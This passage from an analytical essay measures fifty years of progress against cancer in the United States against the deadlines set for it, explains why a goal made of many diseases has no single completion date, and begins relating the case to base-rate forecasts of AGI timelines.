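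For a duration entry, the share of the job done by a given year therefore depends on when somebody drew up the list. The forecaster also cannot assume that the list will keep growing, because the 2017 approval put tumours from 15 types of cancer into one group with one treatment. But the test for the deficiency also divided colorectal cancers, since only about 5 per cent of advanced cases have it and the rest still needed treatments of their own.

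## What had been achieved by 2026, measured against the deadlines

Genetic discoveries kept lengthening the list of cancers, but researchers can still measure progress against a list fixed at the start. *Progress Against Cancer Mortality 50 Years After Passage of the National Cancer Act* (Kratzer, Siegel and colleagues, 2021) follows death rates to 2019 for the 15 cancers that killed the most Americans in 1971, which together caused 81 per cent of cancer deaths that year. It sorts cancers by organ, as doctors did in 1971, so a newly discovered subtype of lung cancer still counts as lung cancer.

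### The fifteen leading cancers of 1971

The table sets each cancer's age-adjusted mortality in 1971 at 100. The figures are calculated from the ratios in The ASCO Post's *Research Letter Examines Changes in Cancer Mortality*, a summary of the study. A dash means the summary lists no later peak.

| Cancer | 1971 | Later peak | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach | 100 | – | 28 |
| Cervix | 100 | – | 31 |
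| Colon and rectum | 100 | – | 44 |
| Mouth and throat | 100 | – | 57 |
| Ovary | 100 | – | 59 |
| Breast (women) | 100 | 105 | 61 |
| Prostate | 100 | 130 | 61 |
| Leukaemia | 100 | – | 69 |
| Bladder | 100 | – | 73 |
| Lung | 100 | 155 | 87 |
| Non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 100 | 159 | 89 |
| Kidney | 100 | 122 | 96 |
| Pancreas | 100 | – | 103 |
| Brain and nervous system | 100 | 124 | 108 |
| Oesophagus | 100 | 126 | 108 |
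| **All cancers** | **100** | **107** | **73** |

Overall cancer mortality fell by 27 per cent from 1971 and by 32 per cent from its peak in 1991, but hardly any individual cancer matched that average. Only stomach, cervical and colorectal cancer had death rates less than half those of 1971, and three cancers had slightly higher rates than in 1971. The death rate from lung cancer rose by more than half and then fell even more steeply, ending 13 per cent below its 1971 level.

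Results also varied by place. Cancer mortality was higher in 2019 than in 1971 in 845 of the 2,930 counties that Kratzer and colleagues examined, and most of those 845 were in the South. The rise was statistically significant in only 41, as many counties have so few deaths that their rates vary widely by chance.

The list leaves out the first cancers that drugs cured, because they were never among the biggest killers. The National Cancer Institute's *Summary of Changes in Cancer Mortality, 1950-2018* shows that mortality among white Americans fell over that period by 86 per cent for Hodgkin lymphoma, 76 per cent for childhood cancers and 71 per cent for testicular cancer. It almost tripled for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and more than doubled for melanoma.

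### Death and survival rates in the 2020s

*Cancer statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's latest yearly report (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026), extends the record to 2023. The death rate that year was 141.4 per 100,000, 34 per cent below the 1991 peak and roughly 29 per cent below the 1971 rate. It had been falling by about 1.5 per cent a year since 2001. The number of deaths still rose, from 608,371 in 2022 to 613,352 in 2023, and the Society expects 626,140 in 2026.

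The fall in lung cancer deaths has continued to drive the improvement. By 2023 the lung cancer death rate was 62 per cent below its peak among men and 38 per cent below its later peak among women. But mortality from womb cancer has risen for 26 years, recently by 1.6 per cent a year. Colorectal cancer deaths are falling overall but rising by about 1 per cent a year among people under 55. In an editorial published with the report, Lara and Hershman (2026) add that more men are being diagnosed with prostate cancer only at an advanced stage, when a cure is less likely.

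The *Annual Report to the Nation on the Status of Cancer*, a separate national review by federal agencies, the Society and the registries' association (NAACCR), also shows mixed results. According to CancerNetwork, the April 2025 edition showed death rates falling for 12 of the 19 most common cancers in men and 14 of the 20 most common in women, but rising for four in men and three in women.

Five-year relative survival for all cancers combined has risen from 49 per cent in the mid-1970s to 70 per cent. As with mortality, survival varies widely between cancers.

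| Five-year relative survival, by period of diagnosis | 1975–77 | 1995–97 | 2015–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testis | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Hodgkin lymphoma | 72% | 84% | 89% |
| Leukaemia | 34% | 48% | 68% |
| Cervix | 69% | 73% | 68% |
| Myeloma | 25% | 32% | 62% |
| Lung | 12% | 15% | 28% |
| Oesophagus | 5% | 13% | 22% |
| Liver | 3% | 7% | 22% |
| Pancreas | 3% | 4% | 13% |

Earlier diagnosis inflates some of these survival figures, so they need checking against mortality. For two cancers, one measure has improved and the other has not. Cervical cancer mortality has fallen by more than two-thirds since 1971, yet survival is no better than in the 1970s. Screening lets doctors remove growths before they become cancer, so the women it protects are not counted in the survival statistics, and those who still get the disease may have cancers that are harder to treat. Oesophageal cancer survival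 has more than quadrupled, but mortality is above its 1971 level, probably because more people get the disease.

The best evidence of better treatment comes from patients whose cancer had already spread to distant organs, because finding a cancer before it spreads cannot help them. Their five-year survival doubled from 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to 35 per cent. It rose from 2 to 10 per cent for lung cancer and from 16 to 35 per cent for melanoma. Better scans may have raised the group's average survival by adding people with very small metastases, but that is unlikely to account for a doubling. For melanoma, the death rate supports the survival figures. It fell by nearly 6 per cent a year between 2013 and 2017, as the new drugs came into use.

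### Cervical cancer and a finish line at four cases

Governments have accepted a numerical definition of elimination for cervical cancer, which they have never done for cancer as a whole. In 2020 the member states of the World Health Organization adopted a strategy under which a country has eliminated the disease as a public health problem once it has fewer than 4 new cases a year per 100,000 women. The strategy also calls on countries to meet three targets by 2030: vaccinate 90 per cent of girls by age 15, screen 70 per cent of women by 35 and again by 45, and treat 90 per cent of women found to have the disease.

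A definite goal was possible for cervical cancer because nearly all cases require infection with certain types of human papillomavirus (HPV). The FDA approved the first HPV vaccine in 2006. Lei, Ploner and colleagues (2020) followed about 1.7 million girls and women in Sweden and found 88 per cent less invasive cervical cancer among those vaccinated before age 17 than among the unvaccinated. The study was not a randomised trial, but the researchers adjusted for differences such as education and income, and the effect was too large for these to explain.

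Australia, which began vaccinating girls in 2007, aims to get below the threshold by 2035. The United States is further away. The Cancer Research Institute's *Cancer in 2026* reports that incidence ranges from 6 per 100,000 in Massachusetts and New Hampshire, which is still above the threshold, to 14 or 15 in Mississippi and three nearby states.

This is the nearest any common cancer has come to the campaigners' hope in 1969 that cancer would disappear like polio. But the standard is much weaker than theirs. A country with 50 million women could have almost 2,000 new cases a year and still declare the disease eliminated.

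### Pancreatic cancer and the first drugs against RAS

Pancreatic cancer is the third most common cause of cancer death in the United States, and it has improved least among the cancers that kill the most people. Five-year survival rose from 4 per cent in the mid-1990s to 13 per cent, but this overstates the progress because scans now find more neuroendocrine tumours, an uncommon type that patients usually survive for years. Their share of cases has risen from 4 to 10 per cent. For adenocarcinoma, the usual type, Siegel and colleagues put five-year survival at 8 per cent.

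Most pancreatic adenocarcinomas have a mutated *KRAS* gene. In 2021 the FDA approved sotorasib, the first drug to block the protein this gene makes, but only for lung cancers with a *KRAS* mutation called G12C, which is rare in pancreatic cancer. A newer pill, daraxonrasib, works on many more mutations. It first attaches to cyclophilin A, another protein in the cell, and together they have a large enough surface to grip the smooth RAS proteins and block their growth signal.

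Revolution Medicines, the maker of daraxonrasib, announced the results of a large randomised trial in April 2026. It tested the drug in patients whose metastatic pancreatic cancer had grown despite earlier treatment. Those who took it lived for a median of 13.2 months, compared with 6.7 months for those on chemotherapy. Nearly doubling median survival is exceptional for this disease, but half of the patients on the drug had still died in little more than a year.

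Researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering are trying to lengthen remissions with a vaccine. After surgery, 16 patients each received a vaccine matched to the mutations in their own tumour, and eight developed the intended immune response. After a median follow-up of 3.2 years, most of those eight were free of cancer, while in the other eight it typically returned after about 13 months. The trial had no comparison group, and people whose immune systems respond well to a vaccine may be healthier to begin with, so a larger randomised trial is needed to show whether the vaccine made the difference.

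### Prevention, screening and treatment

Counting averted deaths requires estimating how many people would have died otherwise. Siegel and colleagues estimate that 4.8 million fewer people died of cancer between 1991 and 2023 than if death rates had stayed at their peak. This method does not separate the causes of the decline. Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them for breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate cancer between 1975 and 2020, using statistical models of how each cancer develops and how screening and treatment change its course.

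With these models they estimated deaths under four scenarios, which POZ, a health magazine, lists:

- no advances in prevention, screening or treatment
- advances in prevention and screening only
- advances in treatment only
- advances in all three, as actually happened.

The difference in deaths between the first and last scenarios is the number averted, and the middle two let us divide the credit. The results below come from the National Cancer Institute's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors to saving lives*.

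| Cancer | Deaths expected without advances | Deaths averted | Due to prevention and screening | Due to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 9.20 million | 3.45 million | 98% | 2% |
| Breast | 2.71 million | 1.00 million | 25% | 75% |
| Colon and rectum | 3.45 million | 0.94 million | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 1.01 million | 0.36 million | 56% | 44% |
| Cervix | 0.37 million | 0.16 million | 100% | 0% |
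| All five | 16.7 million | 5.94 million | 80% | 20% |

Goddard and colleagues' total for five cancers is higher than Siegel and colleagues' total for all cancers because they use different baselines. Siegel and colleagues start from the 1991 death rate, which already reflected decades of warnings about smoking, while Goddard and colleagues compare actual deaths with the number expected if those warnings had had no effect.

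The last row largely supports Bailar, who had argued since 1986 that prevention would do more than treatment, but mostly because of tobacco. For the four cancers other than lung cancer, treatment accounts for about 45 per cent of the averted deaths. Goddard and colleagues attribute few of the averted lung cancer deaths to treatment because it mostly relieved symptoms before 2014, and their data end in 2020, when immunotherapy had only recently come into wide use.

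The choice of cancers also favours prevention and screening. The Institute chose these five partly because doctors know how to prevent them, detect them early or treat them. They cause less than half of all cancer deaths, and the cancers left out include childhood leukaemia, Hodgkin lymphoma and chronic myeloid leukaemia, where drugs account for almost all the improvement. The model also omits the harm screening does through false alarms and unnecessary treatment. That matters most for prostate cancer, where researchers still disagree about how many lives the PSA test saves.

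### How much of the decline to credit to the Act

Kratzer and colleagues write that mortality fell "in the wake of expanded investment" after the Act, which gives the order of events without claiming that the investment caused the decline. The Institute's annual budget rose from $227 million in 1971 to $6.01 billion in 2019, which the American Cancer Society's *A Half Century of Progress in ‘War on Cancer’* (2021) describes as a 25-fold increase. Consumer prices rose about sixfold in that time, so the real increase was roughly fourfold.

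The fall in smoking, the largest single cause of the decline, had the least to do with the Act. The Surgeon General had published his report on smoking and lung cancer in 1964, and the Society credits the fall to public awareness, cigarette taxes and smoke-free laws. Cervical screening was also well established by 1971, and stomach cancer had been declining for decades without anyone planning it. But Kaluzny and O'Brien (2020) point out that the Act required the Institute to fund work on prevention and diagnosis as well as treatment, and some of that money later went into campaigns against smoking.

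Giving the Act all the credit for treatment and none for prevention or screening would attribute about 1.2 million averted deaths from the five cancers to it. This overcounts because drug companies and foreign researchers developed many of the treatments, and undercounts because some of the Institute's research improved prevention. Nobody has measured either error.

*Progress in cancer epidemiology* (La Vecchia, Negri and Carioli, 2021) estimates that the 27 countries of the European Union avoided almost 5 million cancer deaths between 1989 and 2021. A third of these were from stomach cancer and another 1.2 million from lung cancer in men. In Canada, preventive measures and cheap screening tests have done the most to reduce mortality, according to *Progress in site-specific cancer mortality in Canada over the last 70 years*. So cancer mortality also fell a lot in places where the American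 law did not apply. But Europeans and Canadians used drugs and knowledge that American taxpayers had paid for, so we cannot infer from these declines what would have happened if Congress had never passed the Act.

### Every deadline and its outcome

The missed bicentennial did not stop people from setting dates. The later ones mostly came with a number that statisticians could check.

| Author and year | Goal | Deadline | Outcome |
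|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens Committee, 1969; Congress, 1970 | Conquer cancer | 1976 | Missed: mortality kept rising until 1991 |
| National Cancer Institute, mid-1980s | Halve cancer mortality | 2000 | Missed: it fell by 5 to 6% |
| American Cancer Society, 1990s | Halve mortality and cut incidence by a quarter, from 1990 levels | 2015 | Missed: mortality fell by 26% |
| Andrew von Eschenbach, the Institute's director, 2003 | Eliminate suffering and death from cancer | 2015 | Missed: almost 600,000 Americans died of cancer that year |
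| Healthy People 2020, a federal health plan, 2010 | Cut mortality by 10% from its 2007 level | 2020 | Met by 2016 |
| Cancer Moonshot, 2022 | Cut mortality by at least half | 2047 | Open: the current pace would give about 31% |

The Institute's goal for 2000 depended on people changing their behaviour as much as on science. Its planners assumed, for example, that the share of adults who smoked would fall to 15 per cent by 2000. It was 23 per cent that year, and did not reach 11 per cent until 2023. Even if smoking had fallen on schedule, much of the benefit would have come after the deadline, because lung cancer takes so long to develop.

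The American Cancer Society came closer to its mortality goal, but fell short because progress was uneven across cancers. In a review for the Society, Byers and colleagues (2016) found that between 1990 and 2015 men's mortality fell by 53 per cent for prostate cancer, 47 per cent for colorectal cancer and 45 per cent for lung cancer, while women's fell by 39 per cent for breast cancer. If mortality from every cancer had fallen this much, the Society would have nearly met its goal. But women's lung cancer mortality fell by only 8 per cent, and mortality from all the less common cancers together fell by 13 per cent among men and 17 per cent among women. The Society also missed its incidence goal, because the rate among women rose.

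Von Eschenbach's goal was the boldest since 1976. He hoped that doctors would catch cancer early or control it for so long that patients would die of something else, though he did not expect to eliminate the disease itself. Imatinib had been on the market for two years, which made this hope understandable. But he proposed to end all cancer deaths in twelve years when the death rate was falling by between 1 and 2 per cent a year, and his goal had no intermediate target that would have shown by about 2008 how far behind it was.

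The only goal in the table that was met was also the least ambitious. Healthy People 2020 set a goal of reducing the death rate from 179.3 per 100,000 to 161.4. At 1.5 per cent a year, the pace since 2001, the rate would fall by about 18 per cent between 2007 and 2020, so the goal required little more than half the decline expected from the existing trend. The CDC's *Cancer Deaths* (2023) gives a rate of 155.8 for 2016, so the country met the goal four years early. The 2030 goal of 122.7 is more demanding and would take a decline of 2 per cent a year from the 2023 level.

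### The Moonshot after the budget fights of 2025 and 2026

President Obama launched the **Cancer Moonshot** in January 2016, put Vice President Biden in charge, and called for making America "the country that cures cancer once and for all". Its working aim was to make ten years of progress in five, but nobody had defined a year of progress. When Biden relaunched it as President in February 2022, he still spoke of ending cancer "as we know it", but added a target of cutting the death rate by at least half in 25 years.

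Siegel and colleagues give a death rate of 143.6 for 2022, so the target for 2047 is about 72. Reaching it would take a decline of 2.7 per cent every year. The country's rate has fallen by 1.5 per cent a year since 2001, and at that pace it would be about 98 in 2047 and would halve around 2068. In *Shooting for the Moon*, Banik, Ruan and colleagues considered a similar goal for Canada and found that existing measures could prevent only about 30 per cent of cancer deaths by 2050. The Moonshot therefore depends on new advances or on much wider use of existing ones.

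Its political support has also weakened. The White House office that ran it did not outlast Biden's presidency. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled or delayed many research grants and proposed to cut the Institute's budget for 2026 from about $7.2 billion to $4.5 billion. Congress refused, and a law of February 2026 raised the budget slightly. But the Institute had funded a smaller share of applications in 2025, partly because the administration made it pay for more multi-year grants in advance.

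Siegel and colleagues warn that proposed cuts to research and health insurance threaten further progress. The insurance cuts would probably do harm sooner. People who lose insurance may miss screening and treatment within months, whereas a cancelled laboratory project might have led to a drug ten or twenty years later. The death rate in the next few years will therefore show little of the damage to research.

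### From a cure to a percentage

Over fifty years the official goal shifted, though not steadily, from curing cancer towards reducing mortality by a percentage. Von Eschenbach's more ambitious goal came after two attempts to halve mortality, and presidents kept talking about cures while their officials worked with rates. Scientists changed their language more consistently. When the 2026 statistics came out, Rebecca Siegel said in a news release quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that research had turned many cancers "from a death sentence into a chronic disease". She called this a "stunning victory", although 30 per cent of patients still do not survive five years.

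Anyone can check whether a percentage target has been met. The mortality tables showed in 2000 that the cancer death rate had not halved, whereas nobody could prove in 1976 that cancer research had not achieved "extraordinary rewards". Planners can also measure progress towards a percentage every year. But 50 per cent is a round number with no medical meaning. If the Moonshot succeeds, the country will be able to date the halving, though hundreds of thousands of people will probably still be dying of cancer each year.

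### What AI company leaders predict

Leaders of AI companies have recently revived the older kind of promise. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95 per cent or more, though some rare and difficult cancers might remain. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. That September, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that AI with ten gigawatts of computing power might work out how to cure cancer.

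Amodei gave the most detailed argument. He began by saying that the cancer death rate had been falling by about 2 per cent a year, and concluded that human scientists were already on course to eliminate most cancer in 50 years. This is true only in a weak sense, because a decline of 2 per cent a year for 50 years would cut mortality by 64 per cent, and the actual decline of 1.5 per cent a year would cut it by 53 per cent. For a 95 per cent cut in ten years, the death rate would have to fall by 26 per cent a year, about seventeen times as fast as now.

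Sceptics reply that cancer medicine is held back by the failure of most new drugs in human trials, not by a shortage of intelligence. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) estimated that only 3.4 per cent of cancer drug programmes that entered human trials between 2000 and 2015 led to an approval, compared with 13.8 per cent for all diseases. Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021) argued that finding candidate drugs faster would therefore help much less than choosing better ones. To choose better, researchers need to know how a drug will act in the human body, and they can learn much of this only by running the trial.

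The few early results for drugs that AI helped to discover fit this view. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That was well above the usual rate. About 40 per cent passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, much the same as for other drugs.

Amodei had anticipated the point about trials, arguing that they are slow largely because most new drugs work only a little, so detecting the benefit takes many patients and several years. Imatinib supports his argument, since its effect was so large that the FDA approved it within three years of the first trial. An AI that could find a drug as good as imatinib for each cancer would shorten the trials as well as the search. But chronic myeloid leukaemia, which imatinib treats, was easy to treat mainly because one gene drives it. Pancreatic cancer has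 more complicated causes, which an AI could not change however intelligent it was.

Prevention is harder to speed up, because cancers take years or decades to develop. The Swedish evidence that the HPV vaccine prevents invasive cancer came fourteen years after the vaccine was approved, although researchers had shown much earlier that it prevents the growths that lead to cancer. Knowledge can also go unused. In 1964, scientists knew that smoking causes lung cancer, and 42 per cent of American adults smoked. Tobacco control later averted more deaths than all the other advances in Goddard and colleagues' model combined. In 2022, only 18 per cent of those eligible for lung cancer screening had been screened in the past year. Twenty years after the FDA approved the HPV vaccine, coverage is 84 per cent in Rhode Island and 38 per cent in Mississippi.

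## Why a goal made of many diseases has no single completion date

Between 1971 and 2019, death rates from stomach and cervical cancer fell by about 70 per cent, while the rate for pancreatic cancer rose slightly. The conquest of cancer is a **diffuse goal**, meaning that it has many parts that people can achieve at different times and no agreed test for the whole. Its completion is hard to date for three reasons: people conquer the diseases at different times, success against each one comes in degrees, and the list of diseases changes during the work. Another project might have only one of these difficulties, so it helps to separate them.

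### Diseases that yield at different times

Differences in when cures arrive can alone spread a project over a century. In an invented example, a list of 15 diseases never changes, and each disease is either cured or not. Every year researchers have the same small chance of curing any given disease, whatever has happened to the others, and the average wait for each cure is 30 years. Statisticians call this an exponential waiting time.

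While all 15 diseases remain, a cure for any of them would be the first, so the expected wait is 30/15, or 2 years. The next cure has to come from the remaining 14 and takes another 30/14 years on average. The expected time until the k-th cure is therefore

30 × (1/15 + 1/14 + ... + 1/(16 − k)) years.

The first column of figures below uses this formula. The other two show what happens if some diseases share a cure.

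| Expected years until | 15 separate discoveries | 3 discoveries, each curing 5 diseases | 1 discovery curing all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cure | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Fourth cure | 9.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Eighth cure | 21.8 | 25 | 30 |
| Twelfth cure | 44.5 | 55 | 30 |
| Last cure | 99.5 | 55 | 30 |

The average wait for any one disease is 30 years in every column, so the diseases are equally hard in all three, and only the spread of dates differs. If one discovery cures them all, the cures arrive on a single date, though nobody can know it in advance. With 15 independent discoveries, the first is expected in year 2 and the last just before year 100. A forecaster should therefore look for correlation between the parts of a goal, meaning how much success on one tends to coincide with success on the others.

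A **conjunctive goal** is one that people reach only when they have reached every part of it. Davidson's work on AGI includes a model of goals with several parts. In the example with separate discoveries, the last cure would come between year 51 and year 170 in nine cases out of ten. After 55 years, about as long as has passed since the Act, researchers would on average have cured 12.6 of the 15 diseases, but even if nobody had made a mistake, there would be only a 7 per cent chance that they had cured them all.

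More money could bring the cures sooner, but their dates would still be far apart. If it halved the average wait to 15 years, the first cure would be expected after 1 year and the last after about 50. Differences in difficulty push the last date back further. If two diseases each take 30 years on average to cure, the expected time to cure both is 45 years, but if one averages 10 years and the other 50, it is almost 52.

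Real cancers are only partly correlated. The American Cancer Society attributes the falls in lung, mouth and bladder cancer deaths largely to the decline in smoking, and the falls in breast and colorectal cancer deaths mainly to screening and better treatment. But even cancers that share a cause did not decline on the same schedule. Lung cancer mortality rose by more than half after 1971 before it fell, while mortality from cancers of the mouth and throat never went above its 1971 level. From 2018 to 2022, according to the National Cancer Institute, men's death rate from lung cancer fell by 4.5 per cent a year while their death rate from mouth and throat cancers rose. HPV, which causes many throat cancers, is a likely reason for the rise.

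### Below the 1971 rate, halved or nearly eliminated

Each invented disease was either cured or not, but a real cancer's death rate can fall by any amount. The table gives the results of three tests for the 15 cancers that Kratzer and colleagues followed to 2019, and for all cancers combined. "Nearly eliminated" means a 90 per cent fall in the death rate. The falls in the last two rows start from each cancer's peak death rate, or from its 1971 rate if it had no later peak.

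| Test | Cancers that passed by 2019 | Date for all cancers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate below its 1971 level | 12 of 15 | About 2000 |
| Death rate halved | 4 of 15 | About 2041 |
| Nearly eliminated | 0 of 15 | About 2148 |

The last two dates assume that the overall rate, 141.4 per 100,000 in 2023, keeps falling by 1.5 per cent a year. Nobody can know whether that decline will continue for more than a century, so 2148 is only an illustration. A forecaster who counts from 1971 would get about 29, 70 or 177 years, depending on the test.

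A pass or fail result also doesn't show how much a death rate changed, and it can depend on the baseline. Kidney cancer passes the first test, as stomach cancer does, and pancreatic cancer fails it, although kidney and pancreatic cancer both ended within 4 per cent of their 1971 rates. Whether prostate cancer passes the second test depends on the baseline. According to Medical Xpress (2019), its death rate fell by 51 per cent between 1993 and 2016. But the rate had risen steeply before 1993, and in 2019 it was only 39 per cent below its 1971 level.

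Apparent progress against lung cancer can depend heavily on the baseline year and the age group. The National Cancer Institute's *69-Year Trends in U.S. Cancer Death Rates* gives a lung cancer death rate of 14.9 per 100,000 in 1950, 53.6 in 1984 and 34.9 in 2018. The 2018 rate was about a third lower than in 1984 but more than double the 1950 rate. At ages 35–44, the rate in 2018 was 57 per cent lower than in 1950, while at 85 and over it was almost seven times as high. Mortality from all cancers combined fell by 24 per cent from 1950 to 2018 but rose by 9 per cent among people aged 85 and over.

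Progress against a cancer can also meet a test for success and later fail it, unlike the Moon landing, which nothing after July 1969 could undo. The recent rise in men's deaths from mouth and throat cancers would undo an earlier success if it continued long enough.

### A list that changes

When genetic research splits one cancer into several diseases, the expected completion date moves later, though not always by much. Suppose researchers have cured 8 of the 15 invented diseases when they learn that one of the remaining 7 is really four diseases, each as hard to cure as the original. Ten now remain, and the expected time until the last cure rises from 78 more years to 88. The increase is only ten years because researchers are working on all the diseases at once. If they could work on only one at a time, each new disease would add the full time expected to cure it.

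The list can also shrink. If one discovery would cure four of the remaining seven, only four separate problems would be left, and the expected time would fall to about 62 years. A checkpoint drug that works on tumours from many organs is a partial example, since it helps only some of the patients with those tumours.

A fixed list of organs, like the one Kratzer and colleagues used, avoids the problem and makes it possible to compare years. But a single entry can combine several diseases with different prospects. The death rate for lung cancer, for example, is an average over patients who have an effective targeted drug and patients who have none.

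### Apollo had many parts too

A goal can have many parts and still have a single completion date, as Apollo did. NASA had to solve what MIT Technology Review's *Why We Can't Solve Big Problems* (2012) calls "a bewildering number of smaller problems". About 400,000 people and 20,000 companies, universities and government agencies worked on the program. Engineers solved those problems at different times, just as doctors learned to cure different cancers at different times.

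NASA had one test for the whole mission, and the parts were useful to it only in combination. Its managers could move people and money to whatever was late, or change the design to remove a troublesome part. The cancer programme had less freedom, because success against Hodgkin lymphoma could not make up for failure against pancreatic cancer, and no redesign could remove pancreatic cancer from the list of diseases to cure. But each cure was valuable on its own, so patients could benefit from it before the others were found.

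Apollo also had far more money. NASA received over 4 per cent of the federal budget at its peak in the mid-1960s, while the cancer programme received well under 1 per cent in its first year. This may partly explain why Apollo moved faster, but it explains less about why Apollo had a single completion date and the cancer programme did not, since money spent on separate problems speeds them up without making them finish together.

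MIT Technology Review concludes that a big problem can be solved only if leaders and the public care about it, institutions support the solution, the problem is really technological, and people understand it. It says the effort against cancer lacked that understanding, because after 1971 "we soon discovered there were many kinds of cancer". That is a little unfair to the people of 1971, since the sceptics had already pointed out that there were many kinds, and the same point appears in the memo in Lasker's papers.

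### The Moon and the ghetto

Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia University, worked on a wider version of this puzzle for decades. In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, he asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poorest city neighbourhoods. Part of the answer was political, since people disagreed about what they wanted and who should pay. But Nelson thought part of it was a lack of knowledge. Rocket engineers had a good idea of what would work, but nobody had a comparable method for teaching a child to read.

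*The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) still uses education as its example of slow progress, and contrasts it with the many diseases that doctors had learned to prevent or cure. Cancer does not clearly belong with either. *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (Nelson, 2002) lists breast cancers among the illnesses that had "defied continuing efforts to deal with them better". Yet breast cancer deaths had been falling since 1989, and the death rate was down by 40 per cent by 2016, according to Medical Xpress. Nelson was right that the disease remained a heavy burden, since it was still killing tens of thousands of women a year when he wrote, but he was too pessimistic about the trend.

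In the 2002 essay, Nelson argues that technologies advance quickly when they are backed by a strong applied science. Inventors can use the science to see which paths are likely to be dead ends and to test ideas cheaply without building the whole thing, as aircraft designers did with wind tunnels and chemical engineers did with pilot plants. He adds that a field can progress even when its science is weak, as long as people can try variations in practice, see which ones work and repeat them.

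This helps to explain which cancers doctors learned to treat successfully first. In the 1960s they did not know which genes caused childhood leukaemia, but they could count cancer cells in a child's blood and learn within weeks whether a drug combination was working. Where a trial has to wait years for a recurrence or a death, doctors can try far fewer variations. Laboratory tests predict how a drug will work in patients less reliably than wind tunnels predict how an aircraft will fly, as the high failure rate of cancer drugs in human trials shows. Nelson's account gives a reason to expect different cancers to become treatable at different times, which the invented example only assumed.

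### Three rules for technological fixes

The physicist Alvin Weinberg suggested in 1967 that engineering could sometimes relieve social problems faster than attempts to change society, an idea that Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* describes as controversial. In the journal Nature in 2008, Nelson and the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz proposed three rules for recognising when research is likely to bring rapid progress on a problem. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

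1. The technology must largely contain the link between cause and effect that solves the problem. A vaccine does, and so it works even in a badly run health system.
2. People must be able to judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists, instead of looking for the basic causes of the problem.

The Moon landing satisfies the first rule, because a working rocket and spacecraft will take a crew to the Moon whatever the state of the society that built them. The HPV vaccine also satisfies it, at least for people who receive the vaccine. Screening satisfies it less well, since people must turn up, doctors must read the results correctly and patients must have access to treatment. Tobacco control hardly satisfies it, because it relied on taxes, laws and persuasion, yet it averted more cancer deaths than anything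 else. This doesn't contradict Sarewitz and Nelson's rule, which is about where research produces results quickly, but a forecaster who looked only for technological fixes would have missed the largest source of progress.

By the second rule, the Moon landing and the cancer programme differ sharply. Everyone could see whether astronauts had landed, but Bailar and his critics could look at the same cancer programme and disagree about whether it was succeeding. Without clear results, people look for other signs of progress. Issues in Science and Technology's *Does Science Policy Matter?* observes that the public treats increases in research budgets as a proxy for progress, and uses cancer as its example. Success is easier to judge for a single cancer. When most men with advanced testicular cancer began to survive, it was clear that the treatment worked.

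Under the third rule, NASA barely had a core to improve in 1961. It had sent an astronaut on a short flight on a converted military rocket a few weeks before Kennedy's speech, but no American had yet orbited the Earth. According to MIT Technology Review, the agency did not really know whether it could meet Kennedy's deadline, so the sceptics of 1971 overstated how certain the Moon landing had been. Cancer researchers had drug combinations to improve for childhood leukaemia and Hodgkin lymphoma, and surgery and radiation for tumours that had not spread, but they had no such core for most cancers that had spread. The virus programme had vaccine technology but no human cancer virus to use it on.

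Testicular cancer is a harder case for the rules. In 1971 doctors had no good treatment for advanced disease that they could improve on, so by the third rule nobody should have expected the quick success that cisplatin brought. The rules indicate only what is likely, and an accidental discovery can still produce an unlikely success. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) call the rules a broad heuristic and suggest using them for screening, as one step in a wider process of choosing between technologies. That use suits cancer, because some parts of the goal meet the rules even though the whole does not.

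When a problem does not meet the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson advise against promising success in the short or medium term. They would describe the work as a search for basic knowledge that has a significant chance of failing and might succeed only in the long term. Nixon's written statements of 1971 came close to this advice, but the 1976 deadline was contrary to it. A forecaster cannot learn from the rules how long "the long term" is.

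### Can a definition supply the date?

Anyone can still give cancer a completion date by choosing a test and sticking to it, and governments do this. For 2030, the CDC lists separate federal targets of 25.1 deaths per 100,000 for lung cancer, 8.9 for colorectal cancer, 15.3 for breast cancer in women and 16.9 for prostate cancer. If the country meets any of these targets, statisticians will be able to say when it did.

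The time needed to reach a target depends on the number chosen as well as the difficulty of the problem. If the death rate is falling by 1.5 per cent a year, making the target 10 per cent stricter delays success by about seven years. If the rate were falling by 26 per cent a year, the pace that Amodei's prediction requires, the same change would delay success by about four months. The date therefore depends more on the definition when progress is slow. A country with 6 cases of cervical cancer per 100,000 women would already have eliminated the disease if the World Health Organization had set its threshold at 7 instead of 4.

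The planners of Healthy People 2020 could see the trend when they set their goal, so its early success is better evidence of their caution than of how hard cancer is. A target set before the trend was known would be more informative, though it would still be only one of several that could have been chosen.

A forecaster can see how much the choice of test matters by working out the completion date under every reasonable test. For Apollo 11, the dates differ by a few days. For cancer, the three tests applied to the overall death rate give dates almost 150 years apart, and two of those dates are still guesses.

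## How the cancer case would enter a base-rate forecast of AGI

Because the possible completion dates are that far apart, cancer's effect on a forecast depends on which one the forecaster uses. We can calculate the size of that effect using Davidson's 2021 report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, the main worked forecast of AGI based on past projects. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and hears each year only how many researchers and how much computing power AI is using, and that nobody has built AGI yet. He estimated that this person should give AGI about an 8 per cent chance of being built by the end of 2036, and found anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible.

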